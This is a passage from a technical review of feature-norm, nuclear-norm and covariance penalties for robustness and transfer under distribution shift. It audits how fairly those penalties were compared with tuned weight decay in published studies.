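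The theorem also applies only to a hard limit on the number of features, so it does not cover ERM-NU itself, which uses the nuclear norm as a substitute. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that the analysis does not fully explain results on real images.

### In a small batch, the penalty mostly limits length

The nuclear norm depends on the length of the feature vectors as well as their rank. Halving every feature vector halves the norm, so a network can lower the penalty without reducing their rank. In a batch of one image, the nuclear norm equals the length of the feature vector, so ERM-NU would penalize only the feature norm.

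The batches in the experiments were small enough for this to matter. When Shi and colleagues introduce the method, they assume a batch larger than the number of features. Their ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but they used a default batch size of 32 and searched no higher than 64. The feature matrix for a batch of 32 images has a rank of at most 32, whatever the network has learned.

The table shows how much the nuclear norm falls when the subspace containing the features shrinks from 2,048 dimensions, assuming that all feature vectors have the same length and point in random directions within that subspace.

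| Dimensions left | Fall in a very large batch | Fall in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | about 4% |
| 10 | 93% | about 46% |

In a batch of 32, dropping 1,948 of the 2,048 dimensions reduces the penalty no more than shortening every feature vector by 4%. The penalty begins to favour compression strongly only once the features occupy fewer directions than there are images in the batch. Real features are not spread evenly, so these percentages are only a guide. Even without the penalty, Shi and colleagues found a stable rank of about 50 on VLCS and just over 100 on DomainNet. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one.)

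On DomainNet, complete neural collapse would still leave 344 directions between classes. Even if training pooled 64 images from each of the five training domains, a batch would contain only 320 images, too few to span those directions. The 2.5-point gain on DomainNet is therefore hard to attribute to low rank, and smaller feature norms could plausibly explain it instead. Shi and colleagues compared ERM-NU with two other regularisers, CORAL and MIRO, but not with a feature-norm penalty. That comparison would have separated the two effects.

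### Compression can keep the wrong feature

A more direct test of compression points the other way. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, reversed the sign of a decorrelation penalty, so that training made the features as correlated as possible:

−λ Σ C_ij², summed over i ≠ j

Here C holds correlations instead of covariances, so changing the length of the features has no effect on the penalty.

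They first varied the strength of a spurious cue in a dataset of coloured digits. The more often colour matched the label, the lower the effective rank of the features. When they added the penalty, accuracy fell quickly on test images whose colour contradicted the label and much less on images whose colour agreed with it. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images in which the type of corruption was the spurious cue. Accuracy also fell on the minority groups of Waterbirds.

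The training errors show that the compressed network had learned to classify mostly by colour. Colour matched the label in 95% of the training images. An ordinary network misclassified 20% of the remaining 5%, having memorised most of the others. The compressed network misclassified 96% of these exceptions, and they made up 99% of its training errors. When Park and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from the compressed features, it produced the right colour but a blurred digit, often of the class that the colour suggested.

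The digit determines the label and colour predicts it correctly only 95% of the time, so the assumption behind the ERM-NU theorem held, but compression still favoured the spurious cue. This is probably because the theorem treats all features as equally easy to learn and gives each of them one dimension. A network can detect red with very little computation but needs several features to recognise the many ways of writing a 5, so the simpler cue has the advantage when dimensions are scarce.

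Park and colleagues wanted a biased network so they could use its mistakes to find training images that contradict the cue. They gave those images more weight when training another network. They therefore used much stronger compression than someone seeking robustness would choose. Their result does not rule out a benefit from mild compression, and ERM-NU's accuracy also fell when its penalty became too strong.

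Park and colleagues report that the opposite treatment, decorrelation, did not make the features of SimCLR, a self-supervised method, less biased either. VICReg, which includes a covariance penalty, was less accurate than SimCLR on bias-contradicting images in two of three face-classification tasks, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, offer an explanation based on duplicated features. They trained a small network to distinguish the digits 1 and 5 when colour predicted the label less reliably than shape did. Of the network's 32 features, 26 correlated at more than 90% with colour and only four with shape.

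Copying a cue across several features can increase its influence on a linear head's output. Suppose two cues are equally informative, but one appears in d features and the other in only one. Addepalli and colleagues show that the head with the largest margin gives every feature the same weight, 2/(d + 1), so the copied cue has d times as much influence on the output. With 26 colour features and four shape features, colour would have 6.5 times the influence of shape. The copies don't increase the rank of the features, so counting dimensions would not reveal this imbalance.

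Their remedy leaves the features alone. They retrain the head with an extra loss that measures how well a second map can reconstruct the features from the logits:

‖h − T(Wh)‖

This loss is higher for a head that uses only colour, because that head discards the information about shape. The retrained head used the same 26 colour and 4 shape features, but its output's correlation with colour fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with shape rose from 0.61 to 0.65. Accuracy with random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.6%.

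After retraining the head, they freeze it and fine-tune the rest of the network with the same loss. They report gains of up to three points over earlier methods on standard benchmarks for unseen domains, including DomainBed. Papers have thus reported success on the same benchmark both with methods that encourage more diverse features and with methods that encourage fewer dimensions. Addepalli and colleagues also warn against using their loss on the whole network from the start, because features that all copy one simple cue are very easy to reconstruct.

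### Low dimension within classes goes with poor transfer

For transfer to new classes, the evidence favours more dimensions. Chou and colleagues trained five types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and AdamW, using four learning rates, four weight decay values and three random seeds for each. All the networks exceeded 99% training accuracy and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. Chou and colleagues then measured how well the networks transferred to CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

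They looked for properties of the CIFAR-10 features that predicted transfer accuracy. A simple one is the participation ratio, which they compute from the variances v_i of one class's features along its principal directions:

(Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, but variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. The paper's preferred measure, effective dimension, also estimates how many directions a class occupies, but gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating that class from another.

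Chou and colleagues report on their conference poster that networks with a higher effective dimension transferred better. The correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.68 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.95 for DenseNet-121. The average size of the off-diagonal covariances predicted transfer much less consistently. DeCov penalises a similar quantity, so lowering it need not produce the kind of effective dimension that goes with better transfer.

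High dimension alone is not enough for good generalisation, because untrained networks also have it and generalise poorly. The relationship between dimension and transfer holds only among trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy. It is also only a correlation, and the learning rate and weight decay could affect dimension and transfer separately.

Chou and colleagues then applied the idea to 20 network designs from the PyTorch library, each available with an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. For each design, they predicted that the weights with the higher effective dimension would transfer better, provided that those weights also scored higher on a related measure called utility and that both differences exceeded the measurement error. Utility is low when training has compressed the classes without making them easier to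 separate.

These predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, across nine datasets. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of networks, however. The 126 comparisons come from the 14 designs that the paper tabulates with a clear prediction, and 37% matches 67 of 180 comparisons, which would be all 20 designs. (The poster lists a fifteenth design, with five of nine predictions correct, which would lower 73% to 72%.)

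The much simpler rule of always choosing the older weights does nearly as well, and would have been correct in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers agree with this rule for 13 of the 14 designs. Their whole advantage comes from the other design, a Wide ResNet whose newer weights had the higher dimension and transferred better on eight of nine datasets. The experiment shows clearly that newer training recipes often harm transfer, but it is only weak evidence that effective dimension can identify the exceptions.

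The predictions also failed for the largest vision transformers, where they were correct on one of nine datasets for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L. For both, the lower-dimensional weights were often better, sometimes by a wide margin. On the dataset of aircraft models, for example, ViT-L scored 55.8% with the lower-dimensional weights and 45.5% with the others.

Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images with their original heads. The link with dimension did not hold for these images. Ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best, though not reliably for every corruption.

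### Neural collapse helps detection and hurts transfer

Neural collapse is the extreme case of low dimension within classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measure it with a score called NC1:

NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the means do not vary. NC1 is zero when all examples in each class have the same features.

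Harun and colleagues built networks with a less collapsed layer for transfer and a more collapsed layer for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier part of the network, the encoder, they penalise images whose features lie close together:

−α × mean of log(distance to the nearest other example in the batch)

They first scale the features to length 1, so the network can't reduce this term by making them longer. The loss grows without limit as the features of two examples merge, which prevents complete collapse. A two-layer projector with fixed weights follows the encoder and is arranged to encourage the symmetric geometry of neural collapse.

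They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. Transfer error in the table is the error of a new classifier trained on the frozen features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network labels as familiar when its threshold is set to label 95% of familiar images correctly.

| Network and layer | NC1 | Error on training classes (%) | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
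|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 12.6 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 20.1 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 16.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 33.9 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 32.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better at detection and at classifying the original classes, but worse at transfer. This makes sense if a collapsed layer discards whatever does not help separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image then tends to fall outside the tight clusters, but a new classifier has little detail to use.

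Comparing the two layers does not isolate the effect of collapse, because the projector also comes later in the network and has fixed weights. Comparisons between networks fit the pattern less well. An ordinary VGG17, with an NC1 of 0.77, was more collapsed than the encoder in the table, but its detection error was higher, at 94.9%. Its transfer error of 49.5% does fit the pattern.

The choice of normalisation layer also had a large effect. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation, which standardises groups of channels within each image, and also standardised the weights. With batch normalisation and the rest of their method, VGG17's transfer error was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. Switching to group normalisation raised NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18 and lowered transfer error to 41.9%. The improvement could come from less collapse or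 from no longer relying on batch statistics that do not suit new datasets. For ViT-Tiny, the full method left transfer error almost unchanged, at 52.6% against 52.7%.

Scaling the projector's output to length 1 lowered its NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and its detection error from 68.9% to 65.1%. This agrees with the detection gains Haas and colleagues found with hard normalisation, and it means that limiting feature length can also change how many directions the features use.

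### Compression for new domains, spread for new classes?

These findings would be consistent if compression helps with familiar classes in new domains, where extra features mostly carry irrelevant detail, while spreading features across more dimensions helps with new classes, where some of that detail becomes useful. ERM-NU's gains on DomainBed and VCReg's gains in new-class transfer both fit this explanation.

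The part of the claim about new domains is poorly supported. When Park and colleagues kept the original classes and changed only how often a cue matched the label, compression reduced accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues improved accuracy on familiar classes by making the head use more varied features. Chou and colleagues found no consistent link between dimension and performance on corrupted images. The best evidence for compression is ERM-NU, but because it used small batches, it is unclear how much of the gain came from compression.

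Some evidence from fine-tuning also favours using more dimensions for familiar classes. *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) adapts vision-language models to ImageNet with weight updates that use many directions. The ratio of the gain on shifted test sets, including sketches and newly collected photographs, to the gain on ImageNet was higher than for other parameter-efficient methods. However, the paper concerns the rank of the weight updates, not of the features, and the ratio can be high because the gain on ImageNet is small.

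With the original head, which feature directions remain matters more than how many. In a bird classifier, compression helps when it removes directions that encode the water and hurts when it removes those that encode the bird. Neither the nuclear norm nor a covariance penalty distinguishes between the two.

The half about new classes has better support, but it depends on how much labelled data the new task provides. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, found that pretraining for smoother, less complex features can make new classes collapse into tight clusters too, which improves transfer, especially with only a few labelled examples per class. A tight cluster is easy to locate from five images. With thousands of images, a new classifier can use finer differences, which a collapsed network may have lost. A network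 could also collapse the training classes strongly but the new classes only slightly, or the reverse.

The benefit of higher dimension also shrinks when training on the new task can change the features. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, starting from both the older and the newer ImageNet weights. Networks that started from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both ended at similar accuracy.

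## Were the comparisons with weight decay fair?

Some comparisons were much fairer than others, but none of the studies described so far meets every condition of a fair test:

- The experimenters tune weight decay as thoroughly as the new penalty, and tune it again with the penalty switched on.
- The baseline and the new method get the same number of trials.
- Nobody uses data from the test distribution to choose settings.
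- There are enough training runs to tell a gain from noise.
- The gain under shift is larger than the gain on ordinary data would predict.

### Tuning weight decay a second time

A feature-norm penalty can look useful only because weight decay was too weak. In the free-feature model, strengthening the feature penalty has the same effect on predictions as strengthening weight decay on the head. An experimenter who tunes only the feature penalty would therefore credit it with a gain that weight decay could also have produced.

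Accuracy on ordinary data may not show that weight decay was badly chosen. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small transformers that can learn any of several rules and still do well on ordinary data. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks learned a rule based on the first symbol of a sequence and scored about 55% on shifted data. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned a rule based on symbol counts. A penalty compared with a baseline without weight decay could get credit for a change that weight decay also produces.

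*STaR-DRO* (2026), which presents a method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, recommends treating weight decay as a main robustness setting. The useful range in that paper was about 0.05 to 0.15, and stronger decay often worked better with more groups or rarer ones.

Few studies of feature and logit penalties followed this advice. The DeCov experiments tuned weight decay only as an alternative to the penalty, and the prostate cancer study kept it fixed. Gupta and Sethi left it out, as did the deepfake study.

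### How DomainBed compares methods

DomainBed meets most of the conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings for each method, including ERM, and each test domain. On the photographic datasets, ERM's search covered weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, along with the learning rate, batch size and dropout. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random search.

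They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 networks. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. The third uses images from the test domain, which they do not consider a valid benchmarking method. The table shows results from the first version of their study, averaged over all seven datasets except in the last column.

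| Data used to choose settings | ERM (%) | Best specialised method (%) | ERM on TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 46.2 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 52.7 |

Under every rule, the best of the eight specialised methods beat ERM by less than one point. Under the first rule, the best was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

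Tuning on test images raised ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita by 5.5 points, more than ERM-NU gained on any dataset. A useless penalty could therefore appear to work if its developers tuned it on the test domain but the baseline on the training domains.

The search is still coarse. Twenty draws over four orders of magnitude give about five weight decay values per order of magnitude, each paired with a different learning rate, batch size and dropout rate. DomainBed also trains with Adam, which in its standard PyTorch version applies weight decay as an L2 penalty, so its tuned ERM is not a test of AdamW. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same weight decay range, with a default of zero.

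Some later studies try even fewer hyperparameter combinations. *Moment Alignment* (2025) tried only five per method and argues that this is fair because every method had the same limit. But five combinations cover ERM's few hyperparameters better than those of a method with extra penalties, so an equal limit can favour ERM. The paper also defends choosing hyperparameters on the test domain, because few people would deploy a network without checking it on some data from the new domain. That is reasonable when such data exist, but the baseline must then have the same access to them, and the result no longer shows how well the penalty handles an unknown shift.

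### Re-evaluations in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied a similar protocol to networks that combine video, sound, text or other signals. They trained 7,402 networks in total. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, chose the best settings using the training domains, and retrained with those settings on two more seeds.

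One of their methods, RNA-Net, makes the average feature norms of different signals more alike. Its accuracy was higher than ERM's in eight of the ten main comparisons, but by only 0.4 points on average. The differences ranged from −0.4 to +1.1 points, and the main results have no error bars.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the best method beat ERM by 8.3 points at diagnosing motor faults and by 5.1 points at recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, although they conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. Their protocol can therefore detect a large gain, which makes the small gain from RNA-Net more informative. That result is still only indirect evidence about embedding L2, because RNA-Net balances feature norms between signals rather than shrinking them.

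*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM overall in either of two kinds of test. ERM++, an improved recipe for ERM, came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points.

Gupta and Sethi ran their own ERM baseline and chose checkpoints using only the training domains. Their main test counted each dataset as one observation, because more seeds on the same dataset do not show that a result holds on other datasets. However, with four datasets this test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if one method wins on all four. Six datasets would lower the minimum to 0.031.

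Choosing settings without test data remains difficult even with many trials. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared ways of choosing among 64 combinations of six settings, including weight decay. Zaveri used results on two datasets to design a rule that favours combinations whose accuracy is high and similar across the training domains, then fixed the rule before testing it on two new datasets. On those datasets, the rule beat ordinary validation by only 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. The difference on individual test domains ranged from −4.3 to +2.7 points.

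Developers of penalties often adjust a method after seeing its results on the standard benchmarks. Even if they then choose each λ using only training domains, the method's design has already benefited from the test results. A fair final test needs datasets that were not used to design the method.

### Does the gain exceed what ordinary accuracy predicts?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why accuracy under shift is not enough to measure robustness. One classifier scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

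They therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the accuracy under shift that a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to have. They estimated β from 78 standard ImageNet networks by fitting a straight line after converting each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)). On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs for the ImageNet classes, the line fitted almost perfectly.

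Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness to shifts in real photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, although this did not always help. Robustness to artificial corruptions predicted robustness to real shifts only weakly, so results on CIFAR-10-C are limited evidence of robustness to real shifts.

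A method can also increase effective robustness while making the classifier less accurate under shift. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also require a method to raise accuracy under shift.

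Embedding L2 meets this second requirement on CIFAR-10-C, where it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.1%. Whether it adds effective robustness depends on a trend line that Dauphin and Cubuk did not estimate. Clean accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, an increase of 0.13 on the log scale. The next table shows what trend lines of different slopes through the baseline would predict for CIFAR-10-C, given this increase.

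| Slope of the trend line | Predicted accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness of embedding L2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.7 | +0.4 |
| 0.72 | 84.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 84.6 | −0.5 |

The comparison includes too few networks to determine the slope of the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift. Batch normalisation improved only clean accuracy, so networks with and without it may not follow the same line. Embedding L2 did improve accuracy under shift, but its improvement on clean images could account for the whole gain.

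The main results for ERM-NU don't allow this check because they give accuracy only on unseen domains. VCReg's transfer results don't allow it either, because each new dataset gets its own head.

### An audit of three main studies

The next table compares the main evidence for a norm penalty, a covariance penalty and a penalty that compresses the features.

| | Embedding L2 | VCReg | ERM-NU |
|---|---|---|---|
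| Weight decay | Well tuned for the baseline; no separate retuning with the penalty reported | Kept at the value in the standard recipe | Part of DomainBed's random search |
| Source of the baseline | Trained for the study | Downloaded from the PyTorch library | Figures copied from an earlier paper |
| Runs per result | 10 | No error bars | 3 |
| Networks | One wide residual network | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
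| Kind of test | Corrupted images | New classes | Unseen domains |
| Feature property reported | Feature norm | Spread within classes | Stable rank |

Embedding L2 has the best-documented baseline. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, its 1.3-point gain on corrupted images is 5.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Dauphin and Cubuk tested it on corrupted images with only one network. Their ImageNet experiments used more networks, but only two seeds for each and no shifted images.

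Zhu and colleagues changed only VCReg's own settings, so their comparison isolates the effect of adding VCReg to a given recipe. It does not show that VCReg beats a baseline tuned for transfer, which the test measures, because the recipes were designed for ImageNet accuracy. Weight decay encourages neural collapse, which tends to harm transfer, so weaker decay might also have improved the networks trained without VCReg.

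None of the three studies reports both the feature norm and the correlation between features. A penalty on one can change the other, so their results can't show whether the change in norm or the change in correlation helped.

### How much of ERM-NU's gain is noise?

To compare two averages with standard errors a and b, we divide their difference by √(a² + b²). On TerraIncognita, Shi and colleagues report 46.1 ± 1.8 for ERM and 49.6 ± 0.6 for ERM-NU:

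3.5 / √(1.8² + 0.6²) = 3.5 / 1.90 ≈ 1.8

On PACS, the figures are 85.5 ± 0.2 and 85.6 ± 0.1. The difference of 0.1 is less than half a standard error, so there is no detectable gain.

Each standard error comes from only three repeats and is itself uncertain, so the usual threshold of two standard errors for a significant difference is too lenient. For TerraIncognita, the threshold is closer to 3.7 standard errors.

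Another problem is that the copied ERM figures come from a later version of the DomainBed study and differ from those in the first version, which include 47.2 ± 0.4 on TerraIncognita. The table compares ERM-NU with both sets.

| Dataset | Gain over the copied ERM figures (points) | In standard errors | Gain over the first version's ERM figures (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
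| PACS | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| OfficeHome | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| DomainNet | 2.5 | 17.7 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Only the DomainNet gain is clear against both baselines. The OfficeHome gain looks convincing against one baseline but negligible against the other. The average gain over all five datasets is 1.7 or 1.2 points, depending on the baseline.

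The baseline also depends on details unrelated to the penalty. Gupta and Sethi started from a different set of ImageNet weights, and their plain ERM scored 70.2% on OfficeHome, 2.1 points more than ERM-NU. Shi and colleagues also searched batch sizes from 32 to 64, while DomainBed's range is 8 to about 45. Part of ERM-NU's gain could come from larger batches, and rerunning ERM with the same range of batch sizes would have tested this.

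### A minimal factorial experiment

A better test would compare all eight combinations of weight decay, a feature-norm penalty and a penalty on correlated features, with each either switched off or tuned. The correlation penalty should use squared correlations, because a covariance penalty also limits feature size, which would mix its effect with that of the feature-norm penalty.

Each version gets 20 random combinations of the learning rate and its active regularization strengths. The experimenters choose the best combination on held-out images from the training distribution and retrain the network with those settings on five new seeds. The eight versions take 8 × (20 + 5) = 200 runs. Doing the whole procedure three times takes 600 runs for one network and one dataset, less than twice as many as in Gupta and Sethi's study.

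The main result is the difference between tuned weight decay alone and tuned weight decay plus one penalty. The versions without decay show how the two interact. If the norm penalty adds two points without decay but only 0.2 with it, its benefit mostly overlaps with that of decay. The penalty could also help more with decay than without it, because a network without decay on its head can offset smaller features by enlarging the head's weights.

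The experimenters should test every network on ordinary and shifted images, and record its feature norm and average squared correlation on both. The search would produce 60 networks trained with weight decay alone, with a range of accuracies on ordinary images. The experimenters could fit the trend line for effective robustness to these networks without training more, provided that nobody uses the shifted results to choose settings.

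Five seeds may not be enough for a noisy dataset. The copied ERM result on TerraIncognita implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points between repeats. If both methods varied that much, it would take about 78 repeats of each for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors. With the first DomainBed version's standard deviation of 0.7 points, four repeats of each would be enough. Researchers should therefore measure the noise in a short pilot before choosing the number of repeats.

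The experimenters should also decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter. An equivalence test can then show that any effect of a penalty is smaller than that, which a non-significant difference alone does not show. Gupta and Sethi used an equivalence test to compare separate scaling factors for each training domain with a single shared factor. The difference was −0.13 points, and the test showed that it was within one point of zero (p = 0.003).

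## Why do gains fail to carry over to other architectures and datasets?

A gain that passes every check in the previous section can still disappear on another network or dataset. VCReg gained 5.6 points on a ResNet-50 but only about one on newer networks, and ERM-NU gained 3.5 points on TerraIncognita but 0.1 on PACS. Noise and weak baselines explain part of this. Normalisation layers, penalty strength, depth, the kind of shift and pretraining could explain more, but most of the evidence comes from weight decay and related penalties rather than feature penalties.

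### Normalisation layers

In Dauphin and Cubuk's ImageNet experiments, embedding L2 helped a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation about three times as much as it helped EfficientNet-B8, which uses batch normalisation. This fits the idea that weight decay on batch normalisation's gain and shift already provides some of the same regularisation as the penalty. However, EfficientNet-B8 was also trained with strong data augmentation, which left less room for any penalty to improve it.

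In Truong and Truong's single runs on images with coloured borders, raising weight decay from weak to moderate helped a ResNet-18 more than twice as much without batch normalisation as with it. Strong decay did worse than weak decay only in the network without batch normalisation. These runs tested weight decay, not a feature penalty, but they suggest that the benefit of a good penalty strength and the harm of a bad one are both larger in a network without normalisation.

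The choice of normalisation layer can even reverse a result. Harun and colleagues' method for spreading out the features of a VGG17 made transfer worse with batch normalisation but better with group normalisation.

### The same λ means different things

A penalty's coefficient depends on the number of classes and features, so copying it to another dataset can change its effect. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. The correct logit must then exceed each of the others by

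a = log(99(K − 1))

and the smallest logits that achieve this have a squared length of a²(1 − 1/K).

| Classes, K | Required lead, a | Sum of squared logits | Mean squared logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 41.5 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 83.6 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 132.2 | 0.13 |

Spectral decoupling penalises the sum of the squared logits, and functional L2 penalises the mean of the squares. Moving from 10 classes to 1,000 with the same λ makes the spectral decoupling penalty about three times as large and the functional L2 penalty about 31 times smaller. The same logit penalty can therefore become too strong or too weak, depending on whether the code sums or averages the squares.

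DeCov has a similar problem with the number of features. It sums over every pair, so going from 64 features to 2,048 multiplies the number of terms by about 1,000. VCReg avoids this problem by dividing the sum by the number of pairs.

Even with the corrected formula, a penalty strength may fail to carry over, because the level at which regularisation becomes harmful also differs between datasets. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives an extreme example from adversarial training, where a network trains on images altered to fool it. One penalty was the nuclear norm of the differences between the logits of clean and altered images. With a weight of 4, it worked well for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, giving 50.5% accuracy under a strong attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy collapsed to 11.2% at the same weight, and reducing the weight to 1 raised it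 to 26.6%.

That penalty acts on logit differences rather than features, so the result is not evidence against ERM-NU. But it does show that when a penalty fails with a copied coefficient, the cause may be the coefficient rather than the penalty, so a fair test on a new dataset requires retuning λ.

### Depth can change which rule weight decay favours

The small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* classified strings of parentheses. In training, every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every string labelled false met neither condition. A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by counting or by checking nesting. The out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so networks that counted labelled them true and networks that checked nesting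 labelled them false.

The study covered 270 networks with one, two or three layers and three strengths of weight decay, including zero. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data. Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to count, but two-layer networks more likely to check the nesting. Decay therefore helps under shift at two layers and hurts at three if nesting is the intended rule, and does the opposite if counting is.

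One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, so depth partly limits which rules a network can learn. That can't explain the difference between two and three layers, since networks of both depths could learn either rule. The rule that weight decay favours changes with depth, which also undermines the simple argument that regularisation improves robustness by favouring simple functions.

The study used a toy task and very small networks, and did not test a feature penalty. Still, it shows that adding a single layer can reverse a benefit from regularisation without any sign of this in ordinary accuracy.

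### Weight norms predict clean and corrupted gaps differently

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, found another reversal, between clean and corrupted images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They then asked which properties of a trained network predict its generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

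Their score compares pairs of networks that differ in only one setting. It is the share of pairs in which the network with the larger value of a measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A positive score means that larger values tend to go with *worse* generalisation. The next table gives the scores for the Euclidean norm of all the weights when only weight decay varies, between 0 and 0.0005. The last column uses the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy, which does not involve training accuracy. The scores for the small network follow from the published averages.

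| Network | Gap on clean images | Gap on corrupted images | Drop from clean to corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | +0.30 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| ResNetV2-32 | +0.38 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Small three-layer network | +0.21 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Average | +0.29 | −0.18 | −0.29 |

On average, the network with the larger weights had the larger clean gap in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, but the larger corrupted gap in only about 41%. Weight decay normally shrinks the weights, so it seems to have narrowed the clean gap and widened the corrupted gap more often than not. The effect on the corrupted gap was clear in two of the networks and almost absent in the smallest.

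Several other measures also change sign, in the opposite direction, so the sign change is not special to norms. Training loss scored −0.32 for the clean gap and +0.11 for the corrupted gap, and the sensitivity of the loss to the input scored −0.25 and +0.17. Weight decay changes all these quantities at once, so the simplest explanation is that decay itself affects the two gaps differently.

The pattern is also specific to weight decay. When only the learning rate varied, the weight norm scored −0.11 for the clean gap and −0.10 for the corrupted gap, with no change of sign. Both scores were close to zero when averaged over all settings. Whether smaller weights generalise better therefore depends on what made them smaller.

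The link between weight movement and robustness also depends on architecture. When the learning rate varied, ResNets whose weights had moved further from their starting values nearly always had a larger drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. The score for this relationship was +0.83 in ResNets but −0.10 in Network in Network.

These scores concern gaps, not accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% accuracy on corrupted images has a larger gap than one with 85% and 70%, but is more accurate on both. Nakai and colleagues warn that choosing the network with the smallest gap can favour the less accurate one. They also measured the norm of the weights, not of the features, so the results don't show that embedding L2 would have the same effect.

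They do, however, raise a problem for the weight-decay baseline. If decay affects clean and corrupted gaps in opposite directions, the strength that works best on clean validation images may be too high for corrupted ones. A feature penalty could then beat weight decay under shift partly because decay was tuned on clean images. Neither method is allowed to use the test shift for tuning, so this advantage would still matter in practice, but it would come from tuning and would not show that the penalty learns better features.

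### A gain at one severity may not hold at the next

Even within one kind of shift, which method looks best can depend on the size of the shift. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on handwritten digits with ten levels of random noise. The networks were trained on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods. The small networks that did best at noise level 4 lost more than ten points on average at level 5, and were often significantly worse than other networks under stronger noise.

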